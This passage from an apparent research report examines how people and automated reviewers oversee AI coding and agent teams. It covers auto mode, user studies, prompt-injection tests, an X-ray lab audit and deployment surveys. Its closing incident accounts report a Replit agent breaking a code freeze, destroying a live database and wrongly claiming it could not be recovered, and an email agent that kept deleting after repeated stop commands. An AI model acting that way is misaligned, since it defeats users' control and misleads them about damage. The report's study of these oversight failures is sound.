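When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries a safer way to continue or prompts the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for approval. If it is running where it can't prompt anyone, it stops. The reviewer should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

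Two more checks apply when one agent hands work to another. The reviewer examines the lead agent's instruction before the helper receives it, because the instruction looks to the helper like a request from the user and would therefore seem authorized. When the helper finishes, the reviewer goes through everything the helper did. If something looks wrong, the lead agent gets the results with a warning attached. These checks address the way a planted instruction spread through the rent team, but Anthropic gives no detection rate for either.

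OpenAI has built a similar reviewer for Codex, which does most of its work in a sandbox, an isolated area with restricted access to files and the network. A separate agent reviews requests to act outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the reviewer's effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 720 needed review. The reviewer approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found another way to proceed in four of the refused cases and asked the user in the other three. At the 1.5 minutes per request used in the queueing examples, a person would need 18 hours to answer all 720 requests but only 4.5 minutes to answer three.

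OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3 percent of synthetic actions in which an agent went too far. Trębacz and colleagues caution that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer, and that it does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

### Do people decide better when they see fewer prompts?

If an automated reviewer handles the routine actions, a person has more time for the rest. The earlier checkpoint calculation assumed that this would greatly improve the person's detection rate. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) partly tests that assumption.

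In Yan's experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised one simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as answering email and arranging an airport trip. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, including buying a lounge pass and reading private messages. One group decided whether to allow each action. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions and passed the other ten to the person, including all seven that went beyond the task. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

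| Arrangement | Average prompts per person | Out-of-task actions blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person decides on every action | 18 | 60% |
| Model screens, person decides on the rest | 10 | 54% |
| Person sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 40% |

The model's screening sent every out-of-task action to participants, who approved 46 percent of them. Seeing fewer prompts did not make participants stricter. However, the study took them only about 11 minutes, so they had little fatigue, and screening might help more after several hours of work.

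The rules did worst because people mostly avoided deciding. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the out-of-task actions when prompted. The 16 "never" rules blocked 31 actions without anyone having to notice the actions. Yan assigned the later participants only to the rules group, but the result was similar without those participants.

People did much better in this experiment than in Anthropic's, blocking 60 percent of dangerous actions instead of 13.6 percent. Two differences probably helped: the prompts described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so people had frequent reason to stay alert. In real work, a dangerous command usually comes after a long run of harmless ones.

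### Willison's reservations

The programmer Simon Willison, who had predicted a security disaster involving coding agents for 2026, responded in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) the day after Anthropic's announcement. He accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on prompt injection, and he doubts that any version could stop an agent from installing a malicious software package that looks like a normal part of the task. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

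Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic commissioned, tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is limited evidence about the reviewer, because the attacks succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time against the latest Claude models without auto mode. Most of the protection must have come from the models themselves. If the ten attempts at each scenario tend to have the same outcome, the result is also compatible with attacks succeeding in about 4 percent of such scenarios. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the reviewer more directly by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The reviewer missed 12 percent of them at first and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it.

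*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026), an independent test of auto mode, found that it missed 81 percent of the actions that exceeded the user's authorization when the tasks were deliberately ambiguous. So auto mode's 89 percent success on clearly dangerous commands does not show how well it handles requests whose limits are unclear.

### The argument that only people can supply their own intent

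Three months before Anthropic published its experiment, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argued in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that no automated check can replace people in security decisions. They examined 59 papers, 21 production systems and 26 security add-ons as of April 2026. Of the 21 production systems, 15 asked people to approve actions as the agent worked, 16 let people set boundaries, and 14 let them write rules. Wang, Li and Tian found none that automatically checked whether an action matched what the user wanted.

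They argue that current approval prompts can overwhelm people and turn them into "OK-button machines", and that the remedy is better-designed human participation. They give five reasons why people must stay involved, and the later evidence affects each differently.

**Imprecise requests and missing information.** A request such as "fix this bug" doesn't specify what the agent may touch, and it may leave out other information that matters. Wang and colleagues argue that even a perfect model could not recover information that nobody gave it. The August experiment doesn't test either reason, because presumably no user would have wanted the dangerous commands, but other evidence supports both. When Anthropic examined auto mode's misses, the reviewer had usually recognized the danger but wrongly treated something the user said earlier as permission. In Yan's experiment, 35 percent of those who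 decided on every action let the assistant add travel insurance for $12 and the rest refused, although all had the same task. If those choices reflect what people wanted, a model could not have known each person's preference without asking.

But this supports asking people what they want, and a prompt to approve a shell command is a poor way to ask. Asking a question before the work starts, such as whether the report may include any of the office's own survey data, would get the missing information.

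An attacker who can mislead an agent may be able to mislead the model that reviews its actions in the same way. Tests by OpenAI and Apollo confirm that reviewers can fail under attack, and partly for this reason Anthropic doesn't show its reviewer the material an agent has read. People approved 86 percent of the dangerous commands without anyone trying to persuade them, so this weakness isn't a reason to prefer a human at the prompt. It is a reason to prefer limits that no model or person has to interpret, as Willison does. For example, if the publisher cannot open the tenant survey, misleading the publisher or its reviewer will not expose the survey.

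Wang and colleagues argue that people express their intent directly when they write a rule, set a boundary or approve an action, whereas a model has to infer it. The August results are strong evidence against this for approvals. A click that follows 50 other clicks is weak evidence of what someone wants. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. They warn developers of permission systems that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference, and that an action can be within an agent's permissions and still not be what the user intended. Wang and colleagues' argument is stronger for rules and boundaries, as long as people use them to make decisions, which Yan's participants mostly didn't do.

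**Industry practice.** Wang and colleagues treat the 21 systems as a natural experiment in which companies independently found that they needed people. This is the weakest of their reasons. Their survey includes Claude Code but not its auto mode, which does compare actions with the user's request. Anthropic had announced auto mode on 25 March, and OpenAI released its own reviewer in April. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several individual and team plans. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it is now the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code.

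Companies' choices now partly support the opposite conclusion about what works, but they are weak evidence either way because companies also adopt what customers find convenient. Anthropic reports that, among its business customers, users of auto mode submit about 25 percent more code changes.

Wang and colleagues also anticipate the objection that human review cannot scale. They reply that most people once ignored browser security warnings too, until researchers made the warnings simpler and less frequent. The August experiment doesn't refute this, because it compared auto mode only with Claude Code's existing prompts. Nobody has repeated it with prompts that are rarer and describe an action's effects in plain language. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found sizable gaps in usability, transparency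 and user control, so there is room for improvement.

Wang and colleagues would let software approve low-risk actions automatically, and Anthropic returns control to a person after repeated blocks. Their remaining disagreement is over whether a model may give final approval to a risky action that no person has seen.

### Which decisions belong to people

The evidence supports having an automated reviewer check individual commands. People miss most of the rare dangerous ones and add little as a second check on the same prompts. They contribute more by deciding the purpose of the work and what the agents are allowed to access.

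| Decision | Who should make it | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual commands during the work | Automated reviewer | 89% of dangerous commands blocked, against 13.6% by people |
| Which files, tools and destinations the agents can reach | A person in advance, with software enforcing it | "Never" rules worked without anyone's attention, while "ask" rules mostly led to approval |
| Goals, plans and unclear instructions | A person | Users reject 39% of plans, and automated reviewers misjudge what users have authorized |
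| Serious actions that nobody can undo | Both | Automated reviewers still miss some, and no study has measured careful human review |

The last row has the least evidence behind it. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and 65 percent of developers in Wu and colleagues' survey wanted agents to check with them before changing critical or security-sensitive code. This is reasonable because such decisions are few enough for a person to investigate. But Yan's participants approved almost half of the out-of-task actions that a model had picked out for them, so a person's approval should not be the only barrier.

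For the rent report, the supervisor would approve the plan and the final upload, and an automated reviewer would check the commands in between. Software would enforce the limits suggested earlier for the tenant survey and uploads, even if the supervisor clicked "approve".

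## Records of working systems: what human supervisors contribute to agent teams

In most of the experiments above, researchers had planted the faults and so knew where they were, and the work ended within an hour or two. Records of working systems don't come with a list of known faults, but they cover real tasks, unplanned errors, and supervisors who need the result. An unusually detailed record of a person supervising an agent team comes from an X-ray laboratory.

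### One scientist and five agents

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions, totaling more than 50 active hours, at a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. One scientist and a team of Claude agents studied films made of nanoparticles. In the main sample, tiny rods either lay flat in layers or stood upright in a hexagonal pattern, and the scientist wanted to know where each arrangement occurred.

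The team measured one spot at a time. After each measurement, software analyzed the X-ray pattern, and a statistical model used the results so far to choose the next spot.

| Participant | Job | Share of messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scientist | Sets goals, asks questions, approves changes | 17% |
| Lead agent | Turns goals into tasks and delegates them | 69% |
| Operator agent | Runs the instrument | 2% |
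| Analysis agent | Extracts results from the X-ray patterns | 5% |
| Steering agent | Sets up the model that chooses the next spot | 4% |
| Writer agent | Draws live maps and reports progress | 2% |

The scientist usually worked through the lead agent but could message any other agent directly, and the agents also wrote to each other. The agents wrote and adjusted three programs that exchanged positions and results through text files, and no language model chose the individual spots. The scientist could disconnect the whole team from the instrument by closing one connecting program, and fixed motor limits guarded against unsafe movements.

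Each session took about two hours to set up before the first autonomous measurement. A basic autonomous experiment at this instrument used to take roughly six hours to set up, and such work typically needs three experts. The scientist asked for 23 changes to the running experiments, such as a new goal or search area, and half took effect within 22 minutes.

The scientist supervised closely, sending 820 messages, or about one every four minutes. By the audit's labels, about a third of these were decisions, about a quarter each were ideas and questions, and only about 4 percent were mainly corrections.

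The scientist could not have supervised by reading everything. The participants produced about 6.6 million tokens, of which the scientist wrote about 18,000. Reading them all would take more than 300 hours, assuming three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute.

### How the audit assigned errors and catches

After the sessions, an audit agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 read the complete transcripts. It first labeled the purpose of each message without seeing who had sent it. Two separate passes then listed the ideas, decisions, findings and corrections in the relevant messages. If only one pass found an item, the audit kept it only if two of three further checks confirmed it.

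For each correction, the audit looked for the message that introduced the error, the first message to show that something was wrong, and the message that reported the fix. It also traced decisions back to the ideas and findings behind them, and forward to the code changes they led to and the results of those changes. Each link again needed two votes out of three.

This is easier than the failure attribution described earlier, because in every case a participant had already pointed out the error. The audit therefore omits errors that nobody noticed.

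### Who made the errors and who caught them

The audit found 392 corrections. The percentages below are shares of each session's corrections.

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corrections | 87 | 162 | 143 |
| Lead agent introduced the error | 61% | 45% | 45% |
| Another agent introduced it | 28% | 40% | 40% |
| Scientist introduced it | 6% | 6% | 5% |
| Scientist caught someone else's error | 18% | 8% | 18% |
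| Lead agent caught someone else's error | 18% | 25% | 22% |
| Another agent caught someone else's error | 24% | 42% | 22% |
| Participant caught its own error | 39% | 25% | 38% |

(In the remaining cases, the audit found no message that introduced the error.)

The lead agent introduced the most errors, but it produced 74 to 86 percent of the tokens, so it made fewer errors per token than the other agents. The scientist caught 55 errors that came from elsewhere, about one per hour of work. Agents caught most of the rest, including many of their own.

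The scientist's share was lowest in the second session, at 8 percent. Luthra and colleagues suggest that this was because the lead agent had a smaller context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. The software had to condense the lead agent's history 21 times, compared with once or twice in the other sessions. The lead agent then made mistaken statements about the other agents' programs, and the agents responsible for those programs corrected many of them. The scientist may have had no less to contribute in that session, since the total included more errors that agents were well placed to catch.

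Agents, in turn, caught 19 of the scientist's 21 recorded errors, including a wrong data folder, a value off by a factor of ten, and a claim that the team had not yet collected any data. A team that assumed its supervisor was always right would have built on these mistakes.

Between 59 and 68 percent of corrections involved at least two participants in making, catching or fixing the error. This is evidence that participants depended on each other, but not that they depended on the scientist, because both participants could be agents. About a third or more of the corrections in each session changed only a belief, such as a misreading of a result, and needed no repair.

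Agents look much better in these results than in the 95 failed runs described earlier, where they rarely acted on evidence against an error. But Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, and the X-ray audit covers only errors that someone caught, so neither gives the share of all errors that a team catches by itself.

### A setting that did nothing

In the third session, the scientist wanted the steering program to be able to choose spots as close as 0.01 millimeters apart. The lead agent checked the minimum step setting and confirmed that it was correct.

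The scientist then noticed on the writer agent's map that the measured spots still lay on a grid with 0.05-millimeter spacing. The setting had the right value but did not have the intended effect. After the scientist pointed this out, the steering agent found and corrected the fault in its program.

The lead agent's statement about the setting was true, like the tester's statement in the rent example that all tests had passed. An obvious automated check for spots that were too close together would also have missed the fault, because spots 0.05 millimeters apart satisfy a minimum of 0.01. The scientist caught the problem by comparing the actual measurements with what the change was supposed to achieve.

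The scientist also caught several other problems by looking at results. The scientist noticed that the measurements had drifted toward the hexagonal arrangement when the goal was to study the layers, which exposed a bias in how the program chose spots. In other cases, the analysis had assigned a direction to rods where the X-ray pattern had no valid peak, and one strange value came from the wrong image. Agents then found the causes by reading code and logs. The scientist's only recorded fix in all three sessions was to the program connecting the agents to the instrument.

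This fits the earlier finding that reviewers add most when they use evidence the agents have not used. Reviewers also can catch such errors only if the display shows the results themselves rather than a statement that they are correct.

### Ideas and decisions

Catching errors was a small part of the scientist's work. In the second session, the scientist noticed that one X-ray pattern seemed to have an extra peak. The lead agent asked the analysis agent to compare that pattern with its neighbors. The analysis agent's first program missed the peak, but the agent saw it in a plot and wrote a second program to locate it. The team then used the peak to find the boundary of a distinct region in the sample. A count of corrected errors would omit the scientist's observation.

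The scientist proposed about a fifth of all ideas and made about a third of all decisions. Of the decisions one participant made about another's idea, the scientist made slightly more than half. Between 48 and 61 percent of the scientist's ideas led to code changes, a higher rate than for other participants' ideas. The lead agent's rate was 36 to 45 percent.

These figures suggest that the scientist had control over the direction of the work, but that control is hard to separate from the lead agent's influence. Between 41 and 56 percent of the scientist's decisions took up an idea from the lead agent. The scientist may have independently judged some of these ideas to be good and accepted others just because the agent proposed them. A transcript alone can't distinguish the two cases. The trial with the farming cooperative could measure an agent's influence because it assigned the agent's position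 at random.

### How far to trust the labels

The labels in this audit came from a Claude model reading the work of other Claude models. Two copies of the audit model agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.86, but copies of the same model can make the same mistakes. Luthra and colleagues therefore compared the labels with those of two OpenAI models and two people, who appear from their initials to be authors of the paper.

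Most of the labels for corrections were accepted on review. One person checked the labels for 21 randomly chosen corrections, including who had introduced, caught and fixed each error, and accepted 18. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 64 to 97 percent. The two OpenAI models each checked all 392 corrections and accepted 84 and 79 percent. Counting only the corrections that both models accepted barely changes the share that involved several participants.

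Judgments about the purpose of a message were less reliable. The audit's agreement with the two people was 0.44 and 0.48, similar to their agreement with each other, which was 0.47. Agreement was low partly because the categories overlap, so the same message can reasonably count as an idea or a decision. The rough division of the scientist's messages above has the same weakness.

The paper's weakest claim is that 61 to 67 percent of messages involved interpretation or judgment. In a sample of ideas, decisions, findings and corrections, the model's audit put 90 percent in this category, while the two people put 65 and 49 percent there. The model counted any message that contained some interpretation, but the people tended to count only those that were mostly interpretation.

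These checks tested whether the listed corrections were real, but not how many the audit had missed. To estimate that, someone would have to list the corrections in a stretch of the transcript without seeing the audit's list. Even a perfect audit would leave out anything the scientist noticed but never typed.

Atlassian, which makes project management software, had a similar problem when it used models to judge the quality of agents' code. *Human-in-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (2025) lists the variability of those judgments as one of the company's two main difficulties with evaluation.

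### Earlier deployments: a person at fixed points

Atlassian's HULA system had a more rigid arrangement than the X-ray team. A planner agent identified the files to change and wrote a plan, which an engineer could edit, reject or approve. A coder agent then wrote the code, and the engineer reviewed it before submitting it to colleagues as a pull request (a proposed change to the shared code). The two agents never messaged each other, so the engineer controlled the handoff between them.

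Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues (2024), in *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents*, followed 663 tasks on which Atlassian's engineers used HULA from July to September 2024.

| Stage | Tasks | Share of previous stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineer started HULA | 663 | |
| Planner produced a plan | 527 | 79% |
| Engineer approved the plan | 433 | 82% |
| Coder produced code | 376 | 87% |
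| Engineer submitted the code to colleagues | 95 | 25% |
| The change joined the shared code | 56 | 59% |

Engineers approved most plans but submitted only a quarter of the resulting code. Approving a plan committed them to little, since they would see the code before anyone else did, so the approval rate is a poor measure of plan quality. In a survey of 109 users, only 41 percent agreed that the planned changes accurately matched the task. These users may have been judging different plans, but the gap is a reason not to treat approval as agreement.

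The later drop is also ambiguous. The study counted engineers as dropping out if they did not go on to the next step, whether they had found a fault, lost interest or decided to write the code themselves. Some may have stopped because the software made it hard to return to an earlier stage, a difficulty that fourteen people complained about.

Atlassian continued to develop HULA after the study, and its *Introducing HULA* later reported about 900 merged pull requests. The company has also moved some checking to agents. According to Atlassian's *How we cut PR cycle time with AI code reviews*, an AI agent now reviews every pull request first, which leaves people more time for larger and more critical changes. Atlassian's *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC* describes a process in which people still approve plans, but agents write code in the background and message a person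 when they need more information. *Loop Engineering* (2026), a design for coding agents, likewise concentrates human effort at a few consequential points.

### The 2025 survey of deployed agents

A wider survey found that companies gave their agents limited autonomy in 2025. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 development teams and surveyed people working on 86 systems that were in use or on trial, across 26 fields. In 68 percent of the systems, the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47 percent they took fewer than five. The paper also reports that 74 percent of systems depended mainly on human evaluation.

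The 68 percent comes from 60 answers and the 74 percent from 31, because not everyone answered every question. Even with random samples of these sizes, the true figures could be about 55 to 80 percent and 55 to 88 percent. Many respondents came through the researchers' own events and professional networks, so the sample was not random. "Mainly" may also be too strong, since respondents could choose several methods of evaluation, and 52 percent also used a model as a judge. These figures combine single agents and teams.

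This oversight included fixing the main sequence of steps in advance, which developers had done in 16 of the 20 cases from the interviews. An agent that prepared requests for insurance approval, for instance, always looked up the coverage, then reviewed medical necessity, then identified risks. Some agents that investigated software failures could only recommend a repair, which an engineer then carried out.

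Two teams had a model score its confidence in each answer, then sent experts the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. This is close to the rule that READY tests, but the random sample is a useful addition because it can reveal wrong answers that the model was confident in.

Developers said they put correctness ahead of security, and relied for security mostly on limits such as giving agents read-only access.

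The survey answers date from July to October 2025, although the paper appeared at a conference in 2026. Pan and colleagues warn against treating the percentages as fixed. Coding agents, at least, have changed since then. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that in Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, each user instruction led to about 10 actions on average and sometimes more than 100. That average can't be compared directly with the survey's figures, though they look similar, because it comes from one coding product and an action in one study may not equal a step in the other. The survey is better evidence of why companies limited their agents, which was to make them reliable, than of how long agents run now.

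### How experienced users approve and interrupt

As users of Claude Code gain experience, they more often let the agent run without any manual approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, mostly programming. The share of sessions run without manual approval was about 20 percent among new users and over 40 percent among those who had completed around 750 sessions.

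Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted 5 percent of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9 percent. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic interprets the increase as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary (in this report's terms, from being in the loop to being on the loop).

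That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The Decoder, a technology news site, stressed instead that experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often. They may also interrupt less often per action. In Anthropic's later data, an instruction from a novice led to about 5 actions and one from an expert to about 12. If those groups had interrupted 5 and 9 percent of turns, novices would have stopped the agent once every 100 actions and experts once every 133. The groups are not the same, because the later data classify users by knowledge of the task rather than time with the product. Still, the example shows that more interruptions per turn need not mean closer watching.

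People interrupt agents for several reasons, not only to correct errors. In a sample of 500,000, they most often stepped in to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 percent). In 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent the user already had enough help to continue alone. Claude stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks, and most often did so to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent). These stops alert supervisors to decisions they might not have known they could make.

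Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were less involved in harder work. A person was involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that labeled the data sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

The figures for beginners are already out of date. When they were collected, Claude Code required new users to approve actions by hand unless they changed the default. In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated reviewer the default on several plans, so a beginner may now see few approval prompts without having chosen to trust the agent.

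The kinds of decisions people make may be more stable than how often they click. In the later study, which covers about 400,000 sessions, people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do and 20 percent of those about how to do it. Developers outside Anthropic's data also describe keeping control of the plan. One respondent in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) wrote about an agent's plans, "I take my time thinking about its implication".

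Knowledge of the task seems to matter most when something goes wrong. In sessions that ran into trouble, experts succeeded 15 percent of the time and novices 4 percent, counting only successes confirmed by evidence such as passing tests. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19 percent of these sessions, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else. Anthropic compared similar kinds of work, but a model rated each user's expertise partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user. Steering a session well could therefore raise a user's rating, so it's unclear from the data how much of the success came from prior knowledge.

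### What would have happened without the supervisor

None of these records includes the same work done without a supervisor. In the X-ray sessions, nobody knows whether an agent would have noticed the 0.05-millimeter grid an hour later or whether the team would have finished with a coarser map than the scientist wanted. The transcripts also don't show how many of the 55 errors the scientist caught would soon have been caught by the agents themselves. If the agents would have caught 45, the scientist mostly saved time. If they would have caught only 5, then 50 errors would have remained, some of them in the results.

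For the same reason, the scientist's 18 percent is not a detection rate. A supervisor may catch few errors because they miss them or because agents catch them first. Counting the errors that everyone missed would lower the supervisor's detection rate, but the rate might have been higher if agents had not caught some errors first.

Comparing sessions with more and less intervention does not show how much intervention helps, because people step in more when the work is difficult or going badly. Inside Anthropic, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The agents had become more capable, which may have given people less reason to interrupt them, so stepping in less probably did not cause the improvement.

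A company could learn more about what a review contributes by skipping it on randomly chosen low-risk tasks. Atlassian, for example, could have let HULA skip plan approval on some tasks, with the engineer still reviewing the code, and compared how many changes reached the shared code with and without plan approval. Researchers could also use a saved transcript to restart an agent team just before a person's correction, omit the correction, and see whether the agents find the error themselves.

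Such a replay would work for an error in analyzing stored X-ray images. It would be much harder for the minimum-step error, because a team that kept the faulty setting would choose different spots to measure. Beam time is scarce, and measuring can permanently change a sample, so the researchers might be unable to collect those measurements. They would need a simulated sample, and the replay would be only as realistic as the simulation.

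## Incident reports and usage records: how oversight is skipped or ignored

The scientist at the X-ray laboratory sent a message every four minutes and could disconnect the agents from the instrument. Many people who use agents have given up much of that control, and some who tried to use it found it didn't work. These failures fall into four groups, based on whose behavior causes them.

| Cause | Example | Safeguard |
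| --- | --- | --- |
| The user removes the check | A standing permission for every Python command | Narrow permissions, and limits that a user's settings cannot lift |
| The organization gives the reviewer no time or authority | More requests than one person can read | Enough reviewers, the power to refuse, and refusal when nobody answers |
| The agent acts against an instruction | Deleting data during a freeze | Software that withholds the access or stops the agent |
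| The reviewer receives a misleading account | A false claim that lost data is beyond recovery | Evidence that does not come from the agent |

One accident can involve several of these. The two accidents below each involved a single agent. The usage data come from Claude Code, where a session may have one agent or several.

### Users who switch off the prompts

In June 2026, two months before the automated reviewer became the default on several plans, Anthropic looked at how Claude Code users had set their permissions:

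- 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a standing permission for shell commands.
- 62 percent had at some time switched off prompts altogether or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command.
- 25 percent of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off.

The 62 percent includes people who clicked "don't ask again" once, so it doesn't show that most users worked without prompts. The 25 percent is a share of sessions, and a minority of heavy users could account for many of them. Some users may have worked in isolated environments where an agent could do little damage. Even so, a quarter of the sessions began with nobody approving individual actions.

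Approval fatigue is a likely reason. The payroll company Gusto told Anthropic that constant prompts had been pushing its engineers toward bypassing the checks entirely, so it adopted the automated reviewer.

A standing permission can cover far more than the action that prompted it, because the rule matches the wording of a command, not its effect. In Claude Code, the rule `python:*` allows every command that starts with "python". Suppose the supervisor of the rent report adds this rule when the coder asks to run a program that draws the chart. Later, the coder runs another Python program that deletes old files to make space, including the office's only copy of the tenant survey. The supervisor sees no prompt, because both commands start with "python". A rule that names one file is safer, but the agent can still rewrite that file and run it again without a prompt.

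Such broad rules are common. Anthropic reports that 5 percent allow any shell command and another 43 percent have rules for interpreters such as Python, which run whatever code they receive. It considers the two practically equivalent. The wording leaves unclear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with permissions. In the first case, about 97 percent of the people who wrote a permission had written one with almost no limit. In the second, about half had.

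Permissions also tend to accumulate. Wang and colleagues point out that each "always allow" widens what an agent may do, and that current products have no systematic way to narrow it again. A supervisor who allowed Python for a chart in March may have forgotten the rule by June, when the agents can access different files.

A permission that expired at the end of the task would limit this. Claude Code offers another partial remedy. While its automated reviewer is on, the software ignores permission rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code to run, but those rules apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. Administrators can also add rules that block an action even when a user asks for it, which protects the organization from a hurried employee's requests.

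### Reviewers without time or authority

A reviewer may want to check an action carefully but not have time. The supervisor in the earlier queueing example can answer 40 requests an hour. If the organization sends 60, the supervisor must either fall further behind every hour or spend only a minute on each. The supervisor may also lack authority, for example if a manager routinely overrules their refusals.

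Neither of the accidents below is a clear example of this failure. The failure would be hard to recognize in most incident reports, because an "approved" entry in a log looks the same whether the reviewer was careless or had 200 requests waiting. To tell the difference, an investigator would need to know how many requests were waiting, how long the reviewer spent on each and what happened after earlier refusals.

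*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) recommends that software refuse a request or pass it to someone else when nobody answers in time, and that serious actions require more than one approver. It also warns that when a team's requests go to several reviewers, each may assume that another will catch a problem. The paper's list of threats was drafted with generative AI and reviewed by an expert. The list is useful for checking a design, but it contains no data on how often the threats occur.

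Reviewers' lack of time and authority also affects who gets the blame. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, quotes the researcher Kate Crawford, who uses "accountability laundering" to describe companies blaming their algorithm when something goes wrong. An organization could similarly blame the reviewer who clicked "approve" without mentioning how little time they had.

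### The Replit database deletion

The best-known case of an agent acting against an instruction happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an app with an agent from the programming platform Replit. He had told the agent not to change any code without his permission and had declared a freeze on changes.

According to SaaStr's account, the agent ran database queries that returned nothing, then ran commands that destroyed the live database. The database held 1,206 executive records and nearly 1,200 company profiles. Lemkin had assumed that the version he was experimenting with had its own database, but it shared one with the live app.

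Fortune (2025) reported that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had broken his instructions and had "panicked". This explanation is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model produces explanations of its past behavior in the same way as any other text, and they can be wrong.

The agent was wrong about the damage. It told Lemkin that it had destroyed all versions of the database and that he could not restore an earlier one. He tried anyway, and on 19 July he wrote that the restoration had worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025). Anyone could have checked the agent's claim in Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes as saying that a rollback includes database changes.

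SaaStr calls the agent's false claim a lie, but also says that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on recovery. The agent may therefore have been guessing rather than trying to hide anything. Either way, Lemkin nearly gave up on data that he could recover. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged what the agent told him.

The next day, 20 July, Lemkin wrote that a freeze could not be enforced in apps like Replit. He reported that the agent broke the freeze again seconds later.

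Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and within days announced several changes. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones and improved its system for restoring earlier versions. It also gave the agent access to the documentation and started work on a planning mode that lets users discuss ideas with the agent without risking the code.

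The separation matters most because it would have prevented this deletion whether or not the agent followed the freeze. Better documentation would only have made recovery easier. SaaStr doubts that the planning mode can enforce a freeze, presumably because the limit ends when the user leaves that mode.

According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and reads from a copy. But when the user publishes a new version of the app, changes the agent has made to the structure of the development database carry over to the live one. The software flags changes that could remove data, lets the user try them on a copy and waits for approval. If the agent has renamed a column and the user doesn't confirm that it is a renaming, the data in the column are lost. The design reduces a constant risk to one decision at publishing, but the user still has to read the warnings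 before approving the changes.

Wang and colleagues trace the cause back past the agent's disobedience to a configuration that let an agent doing development work write to live data. I think this diagnosis is more useful than blaming the disobedience, because a company can fix a configuration and verify the fix, but nobody can verify that an agent will obey the next freeze.

### An agent that kept going after "stop"

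In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. OpenClaw is an open-source program that runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through a messaging app. Yue asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to.

Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's post of 23 February and describes the accompanying screenshot. The agent was running commands to delete old emails in bulk. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop and do nothing, and finally wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, including one to continue until it had cleared everything old. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

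According to Yue, the inbox was too large for the model's context window, so the software condensed the agent's history and lost her instruction to wait. The same setup had worked well on a test inbox that was too small to trigger this step. Ahmed reports that Yue called it a "rookie mistake". It also illustrates the earlier point that a good record is evidence only of performance under the conditions that produced it.

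The explanation may be incomplete. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had already deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find and had not determined whether she had missed one. Losing the first instruction also does not explain why the agent continued after receiving three new ones.

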